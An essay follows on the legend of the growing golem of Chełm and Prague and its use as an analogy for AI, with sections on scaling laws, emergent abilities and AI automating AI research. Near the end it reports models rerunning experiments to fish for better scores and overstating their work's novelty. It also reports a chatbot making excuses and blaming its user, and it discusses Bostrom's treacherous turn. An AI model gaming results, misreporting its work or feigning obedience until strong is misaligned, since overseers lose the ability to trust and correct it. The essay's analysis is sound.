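The English translation in *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* (2016), a reposted folklore article from 1997, ends when the golem turns back into clay. Without the accident that follows, making a golem seems a strange but safe custom. The article tells the boots story separately, as a legend about the rabbi of Chełm.

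*How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) describes a tale that was first told about various rabbis in various places, then lost nearly all such detail, and was finally set in Prague. Grimm's text fits the middle stage. Because it names no rabbi, a new teller could give the story to any rabbi he liked.

### Poetry made for publishers

Grimm's text appeared under the title "Entstehung der Verlagspoesie" ("The Origin of Publishers' Poetry"). Nothing in the text concerns poetry or publishers, so only the title makes its report about Polish Jews a metaphor for poetry manufactured for the book trade.

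Wälchli's *Körper ohne Seelen* (2011) credits the comparison to Arnim. As editor, Arnim contrasted this manufactured poetry with a "holy poetry", and beside Grimm's piece he printed an extract from the philosopher Johann Georg Hamann about God creating man in his own image. Gelbin cites the title simply as Grimm's. Arnim seems the likelier source, since the contrast depends on which texts are printed side by side, and the editor chooses those.

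The meaning of the comparison is less clear, and Wälchli leaves it open. The extract from Hamann offers the best clue. In Genesis, God breathes life into the man he has shaped, but a golem has only a body. Publishers' poetry would then be a body of words with no soul in it. The golem's growth could fit too, because a publisher who makes money from poems will want more of them every year, but that is a guess, and the title doesn't single out growth. It is also unclear what would correspond to the aleph, or whether the publisher, the poets or the readers would correspond to the person crushed by the falling clay.

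The growing golem was already an image of something else in 1808, more than a century before the first electronic computers. Arnim's comparison was loose, as he did not adapt the legend to fit it and left readers to work out which parts of the legend applied.

### Arnim's golem and the use against Jews

Schudt had already used the golem against Jews in 1714, presenting it as a sign of sorcery. Gelbin argues that the Romantics adopted his low opinion of how Jews related to God, nature and art. In her view, they used the golem to project onto Jews their own unease about what machines and mass production were doing to people.

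Gelbin's main example is Arnim, whose dining club barred Jews, Jewish converts to Christianity and the converts' children. In 1812 he published *Isabella of Egypt*, a novella about the youth of the later emperor Charles V. Charles loves Isabella, a Romani princess. To deceive a rival, he has a learned Jew from Poland make a golem that looks exactly like her. One night Charles mistakes the golem for Isabella, and Isabella leaves him. According to Gelbin, Arnim depicts the golem as greedy like its maker, and also as deceitful and highly sexual. She sees it as an early form of a later antisemitic stereotype of Jewish women.

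Wälchli instead emphasises what he sees as Arnim's criticism of Charles, who believes that a person can make a living image of God. The narrator connects this mistake with Charles's later failures as emperor. Arnim was a Lutheran, and Charles had spent his reign fighting Lutheranism. Wälchli also points out that Arnim judges the golem by a Christian doctrine about images that is foreign to Judaism, which makes his golem a Christian one.

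The two readings are compatible. Arnim punishes Charles, a Christian prince who ordered the golem for his own purposes, but gives the worst character traits to the Jewish craftsman and his golem. The harm happens because the golem looks like Isabella and has little to do with its size.

The idea behind this golem spread beyond fiction. Gelbin connects it with an 1850 essay in which the composer Richard Wagner claimed that Jews could only imitate German culture and never create it. Earlier writers had similarly described golems as having a human shape but lacking the soul that speech requires.

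This history matters to anyone who reuses the golem today, though it doesn't rule the image out. The growth motif is not hostile in itself, since Emden told it about his own ancestor. It becomes a problem when a writer explains the danger by the kind of person who made the golem, such as a sorcerer or a greedy foreigner. That explanation adds nothing, because a golem that grows two centimetres a day will be out of reach on the same day whoever made it, and Charles would have been fooled just as easily by a Christian's golem.

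Jewish writers later reversed the prejudice. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* argues that H. Leivick, Isaac Bashevis Singer and Elie Wiesel gave their golems the strength, violence and slow wits that Eastern European stereotypes assigned to non-Jewish peasants. Within about a century and a half, writers had used the golem to represent both Jews and their neighbours.

### Prague, and the golem that runs amok

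Judah Loew of Prague died in 1609. Neither his works nor those of his contemporaries and disciples mention the golem legend, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Golem Revival*. Scholem, in his Jewish Virtual Library article, thought the legend, earlier told about Elijah of Chełm, became attached to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the earliest known version of the Loew legend to a comic adventure novel that the Jewish writer Seligmann Kohn published in 1834. Scholem could still be right, since people may have told the story aloud before then, but 1834 is the safer date.

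Dekel and Gurley discuss two other versions from the next decade or so, by the Viennese poet Ludwig August Frankl and the Danish writer Meir Aaron Goldschmidt. In 1847 the physician Leopold Weisel published the version that became standard, in *Sippurim*, a popular collection of Bohemian Jewish tales.

There are several explanations for the choice of Loew. He once had an audience with Emperor Rudolf II, a patron of the occult, and nobody knows what they discussed. His father shared the name Bezalel with a biblical craftsman who, according to the Talmud, could combine the letters that made heaven and earth. In the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, Gurley suggests that as Jewish life changed in the early nineteenth century, tellers preferred a diplomatic and intellectual rabbi to a mystic.

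The danger changed along with the rabbi. Ludewig (2022), in *grandiose Gebärde der Legende*, summarises a plot found in Berthold Auerbach's novel *Spinoza* (1837) and elsewhere. The golem's head contains a parchment bearing God's name. Loew removes the parchment every Friday evening, and the golem is clay again until Sunday morning. One Friday he forgets, and the golem starts to rage during the Sabbath service. Loew only just stops it from destroying the ghetto. He never revives it, and its remains lie in the attic of the Old New Synagogue.

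The golem doesn't have to grow in any of these plots. A golem that turns back into clay every week has at most a week at a time to outgrow the house, though a teller could have let it keep its size from one week to the next.

The rabbi's control over the golem also fails differently in the two versions. In Prague, if Loew forgets one Friday in a hundred, his chance of getting through a year of 52 Fridays is 0.99⁵², or about 59 per cent, and his chance of getting through two years is about 35 per cent. The golem is no more dangerous on the last Friday than on the first, so measuring it would not help him, but a second person would. If an assistant also forgets one Friday in a hundred, independently of Loew, both will forget on only one Friday in ten thousand, and the chance of a safe year rises to more than 99 per cent. In Chełm the golem grows, so measuring it would have shown the rabbi how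 long he had left to act. A second person would help less there, because everyone in the house could get used to the golem's size together.

Goethe probably influenced the change. In his 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The poem is 37 years older than the earliest known Prague version of the golem story, though Schäfer calls it a direct descendant of the Prague golem. Gelbin notes that Jewish authors first suggested in the 1840s that the poem drew on the golem, and that the poem was an obvious model for later golem stories. It therefore seems more likely that the Prague tellers borrowed from Goethe. Their golem, like the broom, is dangerous because of what it does when nobody stops it.

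Scholars disagree about what the rabbi did wrong. Gurley thinks it was using God's name to imitate creation, and reads the story as a warning against giving one person too much power. Ludewig thinks it was putting a holy creation to everyday use. Neither view easily explains why the golem does its chores all week without hurting anyone. The novelist Arnold Zweig, whom Ludewig quotes, explains the timing better. He says that the golem's power and the Sabbath both come from God, and that the golem goes into a frenzy when it is made to break the Sabbath. If so, it is resisting an order, which Christoph Arnold's golem never did.

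Loew can usually still reach the word or name that keeps the golem alive. In I. L. Peretz's story of 1890, which the Jewish Museum Berlin retells, the golem smashes buildings and uproots trees until Loew pulls the magic word out of its mouth. In Gurley's summary of the legend, Loew has to calm the golem and trick it first. The trick may be left over from the boots story, though the rabbi now needs it because the golem is raging, not because it is too tall.

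According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the Chełm story was as popular as the Prague one until about 1900. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg published a book in which Loew's golem defends Jews against the blood libel, the false charge that they murdered Christians for ritual purposes. The book supposedly came from an old manuscript but was almost certainly Rosenberg's own work. Its protective golem became the model for many later plays, novels and films. Some modern accounts mix the versions. Schäfer, for instance, describes the Prague golem and then a rabbi buried under a golem "grown to enormous proportions".

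Some twentieth-century writers also compared technology to a golem without relying on the golem's growth. Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", said that "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production", a remark that Gelbin quotes. His robots are dangerous because there are so many of them. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli, whose family had published *Sippurim*, wrote in 1954 that physics had become a sort of golem because it had become detached from the physicist's soul. His complaint, made after the atomic bomb, is closer to Arnim's complaint about poetry than to the Chełm stories.

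### Retellings in which the golem grows again

David Wisniewski's picture book *Golem*, which won the Caldecott Medal in 1997, adds the golem's growth to the Prague story. In 1580 Loew makes a golem to catch the people spreading the blood libel. When a mob attacks the ghetto, the golem grows taller and taller as it fights and does terrible damage. The emperor then offers to protect the Jews if Loew destroys the golem. Loew agrees, on condition that it may return if the Jews need it, and turns the unwilling golem back into clay.

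Wisniewski's rabbi, Loew, has a much better reason to wait than Arnold's. Arnold's rabbi would lose only a household servant, but people could have died if Loew had stopped his golem during the attack. Loew can safely stop it only once somebody else has promised to protect the ghetto. In *Out of Reach*, a 2026 story set in Chełm, the golem again grows until the rabbi can't reach its forehead, and this time the order about the boots fails.

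The online article *Golem of Prague* summarises a Slavic folktale that connects growth with food. A couple make a boy out of clay, and he comes to life. At first they are delighted, but he keeps growing. He eats all their food, then their animals, and then them, until a goat smashes him. The clay boy isn't strictly a golem, since the summary mentions no holy name or letter that could stop him. He is also easier to stop than the servant golems that only their makers can end.

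Growth therefore appears in only some golem stories, and the best-known version leaves it out. The stories that include it differ on the cause. In Arnold and Grimm the golem grows with time, so its maker can decide only when to end it. Wisniewski's golem grows during a fight and the clay boy grows while he eats, so making peace or withholding food might have kept them small.

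## Writers who have applied the growing golem to AI

In June 1965 Gershom Scholem spoke at the dedication of an Israeli computer that he had named Golem Aleph. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* (2018), he noted that the golem of Prague grew when it became enraged, whereas improvements would probably make the computer smaller. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes but thought the computer could, in some ways, learn and improve itself.

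Michael Rosen, who wrote a 2025 book on AI and ancient Jewish sources, quotes another line from the speech in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*. Scholem said that a golem's creator controls it, but that it may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control". Rosen recommends voluntary guidelines for AI companies and "some sort of kill switch" in case AI threatens a catastrophe, though in Arnold's story the aleph was a working kill switch and did not save the rabbi.

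### Too much computing power

Jeremy Dauber, a scholar of Yiddish literature, wrote the *Sapir* essay that quotes the growing golem of Chełm. Its page headings alternate between summer and autumn 2023, but autumn is the more likely date because *Sapir* published *The Issue on Technology* then.

Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, describes the Book of Creation as an early form of a programmer's manual. One medieval commentary tells the maker to walk around the figure 442 times, reciting an alphabet each time. Dauber jokes that after only 441 rounds the program might not run, or might do something worse. In his reading of the Chełm story, the maker follows the procedure correctly but fails to allow for "too much computing power". He compares this to wiring a modern motherboard into a Mac Classic, a small Apple computer from 1990, which might work for a while and then blow up.

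The distinction between a mistake in the procedure and too much power is useful because it allows for a system whose abilities make it dangerous even though its makers did everything they meant to do. But the Mac is a poor match for the golem's growth. Elijah's golem receives the Name once and then gets stronger by itself, whereas a new motherboard supplies all its power at once, and developers who scale up AI models keep buying more computing power.

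Dauber also leaves out the problem of reach. In the version he quotes, the golem's growth frightens Rabbi Elijah, but he can still reach its forehead. Dauber later writes that the stories tend to agree on the remedy, removing the aleph. He grants that this may not be simple, but he doesn't mention the golem's height as a difficulty.

### "Gollem-class" models

In March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harms from social media and AI. In the talk, they called the new AI systems "Gollems", a rough acronym for generative large language multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Harris explained that in Jewish folklore inanimate things "suddenly gain their own capacities". He added that he was not saying the models had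 minds or goals of their own.

Their main examples are abilities that seem to appear all at once. Raskin showed results for models that differed only in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smaller models could not do arithmetic, but those above a certain size could. He said nobody could predict when this would happen. In another example, developers trained models to answer questions only in English, and once the models were large enough, they could also answer in Persian. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

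The label is therefore mostly about sudden new abilities. In the legends, this fits the moment when the clay comes to life better than the weeks of growth that follow, since Arnold's golem gets bigger and stronger but never learns a new skill. The number of parameters does grow steadily in Raskin's example, but a developer who tracked it would not have known when the model would become able to do arithmetic. A rabbi who measures his golem's forehead, by contrast, can work out roughly when it will be out of reach.

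Their example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, is different. According to Harris and Raskin, OpenAI's models had none in 2018 and barely any in 2019. They were at about the level of a four-year-old child in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old that November. This growth was fairly steady, but it came as a surprise because researchers had discovered it only the month before the talk, when some of the models had been in use for about two years. It is as if the golem had been growing in a locked attic. Regular testing would have revealed this growth, but it might not have predicted the jump in arithmetic.

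They also asked how to feed a gollem when the data runs out. One answer was to have a model write new text and train it on whatever improves its test scores. Another was to transcribe videos and podcasts. The clay boy of the Slavic folktale, who grows as he eats, is a better comparison here. But a model that produces its own training data is like a clay boy who makes his own food, so withholding food would not keep him small.

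### When control makes the golem bigger

In *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (2020), Gábor Ambrus, a theology researcher at Charles University in Prague, applies the Chełm story to the social network's algorithms. He quotes Arnold's account at length and treats the golem's "threatening growth" as a consequence of using the holy Name to get chores done. He doesn't think the golem develops a will of its own, because in both the Polish and the Prague stories it is a perfect servant that intends no harm.

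His explanation of how such a servant gets out of control has two parts. The first comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. An automatic servant does exactly what its master tells it, so the master has to foresee every case in which the order would have bad results. Each instruction added to prevent an accident can cause a new one.

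The second part describes how the work of staying in control grows. Facebook's managers add code to deal with problems such as Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Ambrus argues that almost every added line also makes the platform more powerful and more attractive. The managers try to take care of everything, while "that 'everything' keeps expanding".

In Ambrus's version, unlike Arnold's, the golem grows when the rabbi climbs on a stool, so whether the rabbi gains height on it depends on how much it grows. If a 40-centimetre stool makes the golem grow by 30 centimetres, the rabbi gains 10 and should keep adding stools. If it makes the golem grow by 50, he loses 10 with every stool. Ambrus gives no evidence about which case applies to Facebook, so he has described a way of losing control without showing that it is happening.

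*The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020), an article mainly about films, gives growing strength a different role. It likens the golem's rebellion to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. This scenario depends on growth, but it also requires the AI to turn against its makers, which Arnold's golem never does. The Chełm legend can therefore illustrate how an obedient servant becomes hard to stop, but not how a servant might only pretend to obey.

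### The golem that turns its back

*Out of Reach*, the Chełm story published online in July 2026, makes the most detailed use of the growing golem. It keeps the rabbi, the letter and the fatal ending but changes most of what happens in between.

| | Arnold, 1674 | *Out of Reach*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The golem's work | Housework, indoors | Farming, building and guarding the town |
| Speech | None | Asks the rabbi what its duty is |
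| Regular shutdown | None | Every Friday, until the rabbi gives it up |
| Deaths before the final scene | None | Raiders and a child |
| Order to take off the boots | The golem bends down | The golem kneels with its back turned |
| How the rabbi reaches the letter | Through the boots trick | By offering a blessing, for which the golem kneels |

The trouble starts while the golem is still small enough for the attic. The rabbi doesn't know how to check that it will obey, so he tells it to walk across the room and back, and he is satisfied when it does. Then he asks for a desk. The golem cuts down an oak, but fresh wood is no good for furniture, and after watching it struggle until noon, the rabbi takes a nap. He wakes to find a desk of seasoned oak in his study, with someone else's worn initials under the top. The golem has apparently taken a neighbour's desk. The rabbi has the desk he asked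 for, and he soon puts the golem in charge of protecting the town at night.

At first the rabbi takes the Name out of the golem's mouth every Friday, as Loew does in Prague. During a winter of wolves and bandits he leaves it in, reasoning that clay is not bound by Jewish law and so may work on the Sabbath. He never removes it on a Friday again. The author had in mind the "wise men" of Chełm, who in Jewish folklore reason carefully towards foolish conclusions. The weekly shutdown had kept the rabbi in practice at stopping the golem and given him a regular occasion to decide whether to restart it.

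The town then comes to depend on the golem. The sentries stop standing guard, and the blacksmith stops making tools that nobody uses. Stopping the golem would now leave this Chełm without guards. The harm from stopping it would increase even if the golem's height and weight stayed the same, and it gives people a respectable reason to delay stopping it.

The golem kills because of an order. Its duty is to keep anyone from harming a child of Chełm, so when one of two children playing near the well pushes the other, the golem kills one of them as it had killed the raiders. The rabbi reviews his orders and finds that the golem has carried out all of them. That is doubtful, because he had told it to care for the community, which included the dead boy. The rabbi can call the killing obedience only by reading his own words as narrowly as the golem did. The order seems to have been too vague to settle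 the matter, and the rabbi himself is no longer sure what he had asked for.

A golem that stayed the size of a strong man could still have taken the desk, replaced the sentries and killed the child. Arnold's 1674 story depends entirely on growth, because a golem that stayed small would not have caused the accident. The 2026 story makes its argument mostly through dependence and misread orders, and growth matters mainly at the end, when the rabbi decides to act but can't reach the letter.

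The golem has to stoop to get through the synagogue door, and later it sleeps outside because no ceiling in town is high enough. The rabbi recognizes these signs only after the boy's funeral. He asks the golem to pick up a book, and it does so with its arm stretched out and its head held high, looking him in the eye. When he tells it to take off his boots, it kneels with its back to him, and unlike Arnold's golem, it seems to have guessed what the order was for.

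The ending makes that less certain. The rabbi tells the golem that its new duty is to receive a blessing, and it kneels and lets him put his hand on its forehead. If it saw through the boots, it should have seen through this too. Perhaps it wants a duty so badly that it accepts the risk, or perhaps it had turned its back for no particular reason. In either case, the rabbi can reach its forehead again only because the golem wants something he can offer.

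In a note after the story, the author says that golems are a well-worn analogy for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but that nobody had written about the golem of Chełm. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Dauber had compared that golem's growth to excess computing power in 2023, and Ambrus had applied Arnold's story to Facebook in 2020. Zvi Ashkenazi's responsum on golems and the prayer quorum, which mentions Elijah's golem, now also comes up in "countless discussions" of AI and Judaism, according to the Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025).

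*Out of Reach* may well be the first work to base a story about AI on a letter that the maker can no longer touch. This narrower version of the claim holds up better because Ashkenazi doesn't mention growth, Dauber's rabbi can reach the forehead, and Ambrus quotes the passage about the rabbi's reach but doesn't develop it.

### Golems that do not grow

Most writers who compare AI to a golem leave out the golem's growth. Some use the golem as an image of anything that escapes control. Lüdicke (2016), in *The Golem Lives On*, applies it to inventions that "get out of hand", and lists robotics, genetic research and political movements alongside AI. Jewish News' *Leap of faith* discusses the Prague golem, which became violent after an "unforeseen development".

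Other writers focus on what a golem lacks or on what its maker is doing. In Aish's *AI and the Golem* (2025), the lesson is that raw power without truth collapses. Jewish Journal's *The Real Danger of AI* cites Dauber's point that people who make golems are imitating God. Dauber is the only essayist here who connects the Chełm golem's growth with computing power. A contributor to Jewish Vues complains that much Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the golem's status in religious law, which does not depend on its height.

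In *Golem & AI*, Sovhyra, Vytkalov and colleagues (2026) treat loss of control as malfunction. Their golem kills its master when the "programming failed", or keeps fetching water until the house floods. In one of their modern cases, a film director asked ChatGPT for a script. The chatbot said it needed two to three weeks, missed the deadline, made a series of excuses, and finally told him he had never set a clear deadline. It failed by doing too little, and a more capable model might have written the script.

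Writers neglect the golem's growth because the most famous golem, the one from Prague, doesn't grow in most versions of its story. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* describes trouble controlling a golem as very rare, even in the early modern stories, and traces the popular image of a rampaging golem largely to twentieth-century plays and films. Writers warning about AI usually start from that image, in which the danger is obvious as soon as the golem starts breaking things.

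## How AI models grow: scaling laws and training runs

Chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, which learn from text. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides their training into three stages. Pre-training teaches the model language, general knowledge and broad reasoning. Mid-training adds knowledge of a particular field, such as code or medicine. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a mathematics problem.

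Pre-training is the stage of training that researchers can predict best. The training program feeds the model text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token one chance in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

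### Forecasting a model before training it

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or computing power. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The model's shape, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered. They also estimated that training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations.

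Regularities of this kind are called scaling laws. With them, a developer can train a series of small models and work out roughly how well a large one will predict text before paying for it. Arnold's rabbi had no equivalent, because he could measure only the golem he already had.

The first scaling laws were a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they compared two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that took about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the new model, Chinchilla,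 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks despite being a quarter of Gopher's size. The golem's height is therefore a misleading image of capability if it represents only the number of parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss after pre-training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for limited model size. *A* sets how large the penalty is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. *B*/*D*^β is the matching penalty for limited data. The estimated values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

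For Chinchilla, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for data is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs about a hundred times the compute. Its penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and its loss to about 1.81. The probability that the model typically gives the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 14 to 16 per cent. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, mostly because it was trained on so little data.

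Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the models from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly with its original constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused much of the poor fit, and the program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early. Their corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

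| | Chinchilla | Ten times both | A hundred times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Loss with the 2022 constants | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Loss with the 2024 re-fit | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

With the 2022 constants, the model in the middle column has a predicted loss just below 1.8172, which no model of any size can reach under the re-fit. That floor is itself uncertain by about 0.03. The re-fit still supports the practical advice of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice on balancing size and data robust. Developers now often depart from this advice on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*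 (2026), they train small models on far more data than it recommends, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards.

With either set of constants, each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, whereas Arnold's golem needs nothing extra to grow. On the 2022 figures, every hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the gap between the model's loss and *E*.

But a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss has fallen slowly for years, while models' time horizons, the lengths of the software tasks they can complete, have been doubling every few months.

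### Practice, and longer thinking

Part of the explanation is that pre-training is no longer the only stage that matters much. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is how models learn to solve science problems and write working code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pre-training loss does not measure any of this learning. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning, so tracking only the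 loss would miss some of the growth.

A model can also do more with the same weights if it works for longer before it answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 48 per cent of the time at its lowest effort setting, which is no better than chance, and 60 per cent at its highest. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

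In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a similar effect in a test of how well models design machine-learning experiments. They ran Opus 5.0 at three effort settings, then in a fourth setup that kept it thinking while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose at each step. The fourth setup was 1.38 times as efficient as the highest ordinary setting and cost 53 per cent more, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain.

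### Growth that somebody buys

A model's growth starts with a budget, unlike the golem's. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer often knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long, and that it is usually feasible to train a very large model only once. So before every large run, people choose to pay for it, and they could decline. It is harder to say whether one company would decline while its rivals go ahead, but the rabbi in Arnold's story can't decline the golem's growth even though he has no rivals.

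A training run looks something like the legend while it lasts. The model improves a little at every step, for weeks or months, in a building outsiders cannot see into. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a run's training curve roughly predicts the later part, so a developer can estimate how much the model will improve. The developer can also stop the run and keep the model as it is, which Elijah of Chełm could not do with his golem.

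A model's weights stay fixed after training, however many questions it answers. The public therefore sees growth through releases, as a more capable model replaces the old one every few months. This is an advantage over the golem of Chełm, which kept growing while it served its household, because people can measure each new model's capabilities before they start using it.

But a model can become more capable after its weights are fixed, because users can give it a web browser, a place to run code, better instructions or more time to think. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. An outside tester cannot alter a company's weights, so the improvement presumably came from notes or records that the models carried from one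 game to the next. In the legend's terms, this is like giving a stool to a golem that has stopped growing, which also raises its forehead. Testing a model only once, at release, is therefore not enough.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Harris and Raskin's example of arithmetic, which small models could not do and larger ones could, is part of a dispute that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper gave many examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

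Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sharp rise often comes from how answers are scored. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit sum right, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. As the model steadily improves at single digits, its score on a test that accepts only perfect answers stays near zero and then jumps. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, much of the suddenness disappeared.

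Their argument explains many of the examples, though it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. Someone who needs the sum for a bank transfer can't use an answer with only nine correct digits, so for that person the leap is real. Partial credit also doesn't smooth out every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests, even with smoother scoring, models stayed near chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

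Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 results show how much still depends on the measure. They scored the same runs in two ways. The first score was how much less computing a model needed than a human expert to reach the same result. It had been doubling every 14 months, but began doubling every 3 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The second score, the quality of the model's final result, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. A likely reason for the difference is that most gains in such work come early and then flatten out, so a model that does slightly better overall can pass the expert's final result many hours sooner. These figures concern the pace of progress from release to release, while the original dispute was about the size of models, but in both cases the measure can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

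The dispute seems to have narrowed, and both sides could accept that developers can forecast loss well and some scores tolerably, but cannot reliably say at what loss a given ability will appear. Arnold's rabbi could have worked out when the letter would be out of reach, but a developer who knows the next model's loss to two decimal places may still not know what the model will be able to do.

### AI that helps to build its successor

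The growth described so far depends on people who plan it, pay for it and make the decisions. The golem comparison becomes much stronger if the models do that work themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". In November 2026, the evaluation group METR judged that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this judgment. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

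TasteVal gives evidence that outsiders can examine, although Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each run gets 40 hours on one powerful chip and at most 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

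A model's compute multiplier compares how much time on the chip an expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at an average cost of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

In some ways, the tasks make the models look better than real research would. Each task has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. An AI grader found no truly new component in 540 final submissions by models, but the experts'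 submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not call for invention.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI told Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. In the existing method, which human researchers had recently developed, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

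Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both overstated the novelty of their work. Two newer models did not match the human paper's result either, even though they had probably been trained on the paper.

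This is only limited evidence that models can do routine research but cannot invent. It comes from a single task, and the standard was a method that worked well enough to publish, chosen from all the ideas that human researchers tried that year. Many good human teams would also fail to match it on demand. The newer models' failure is more informative, since they probably knew the method and still could not fully implement it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* provides similar evidence. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

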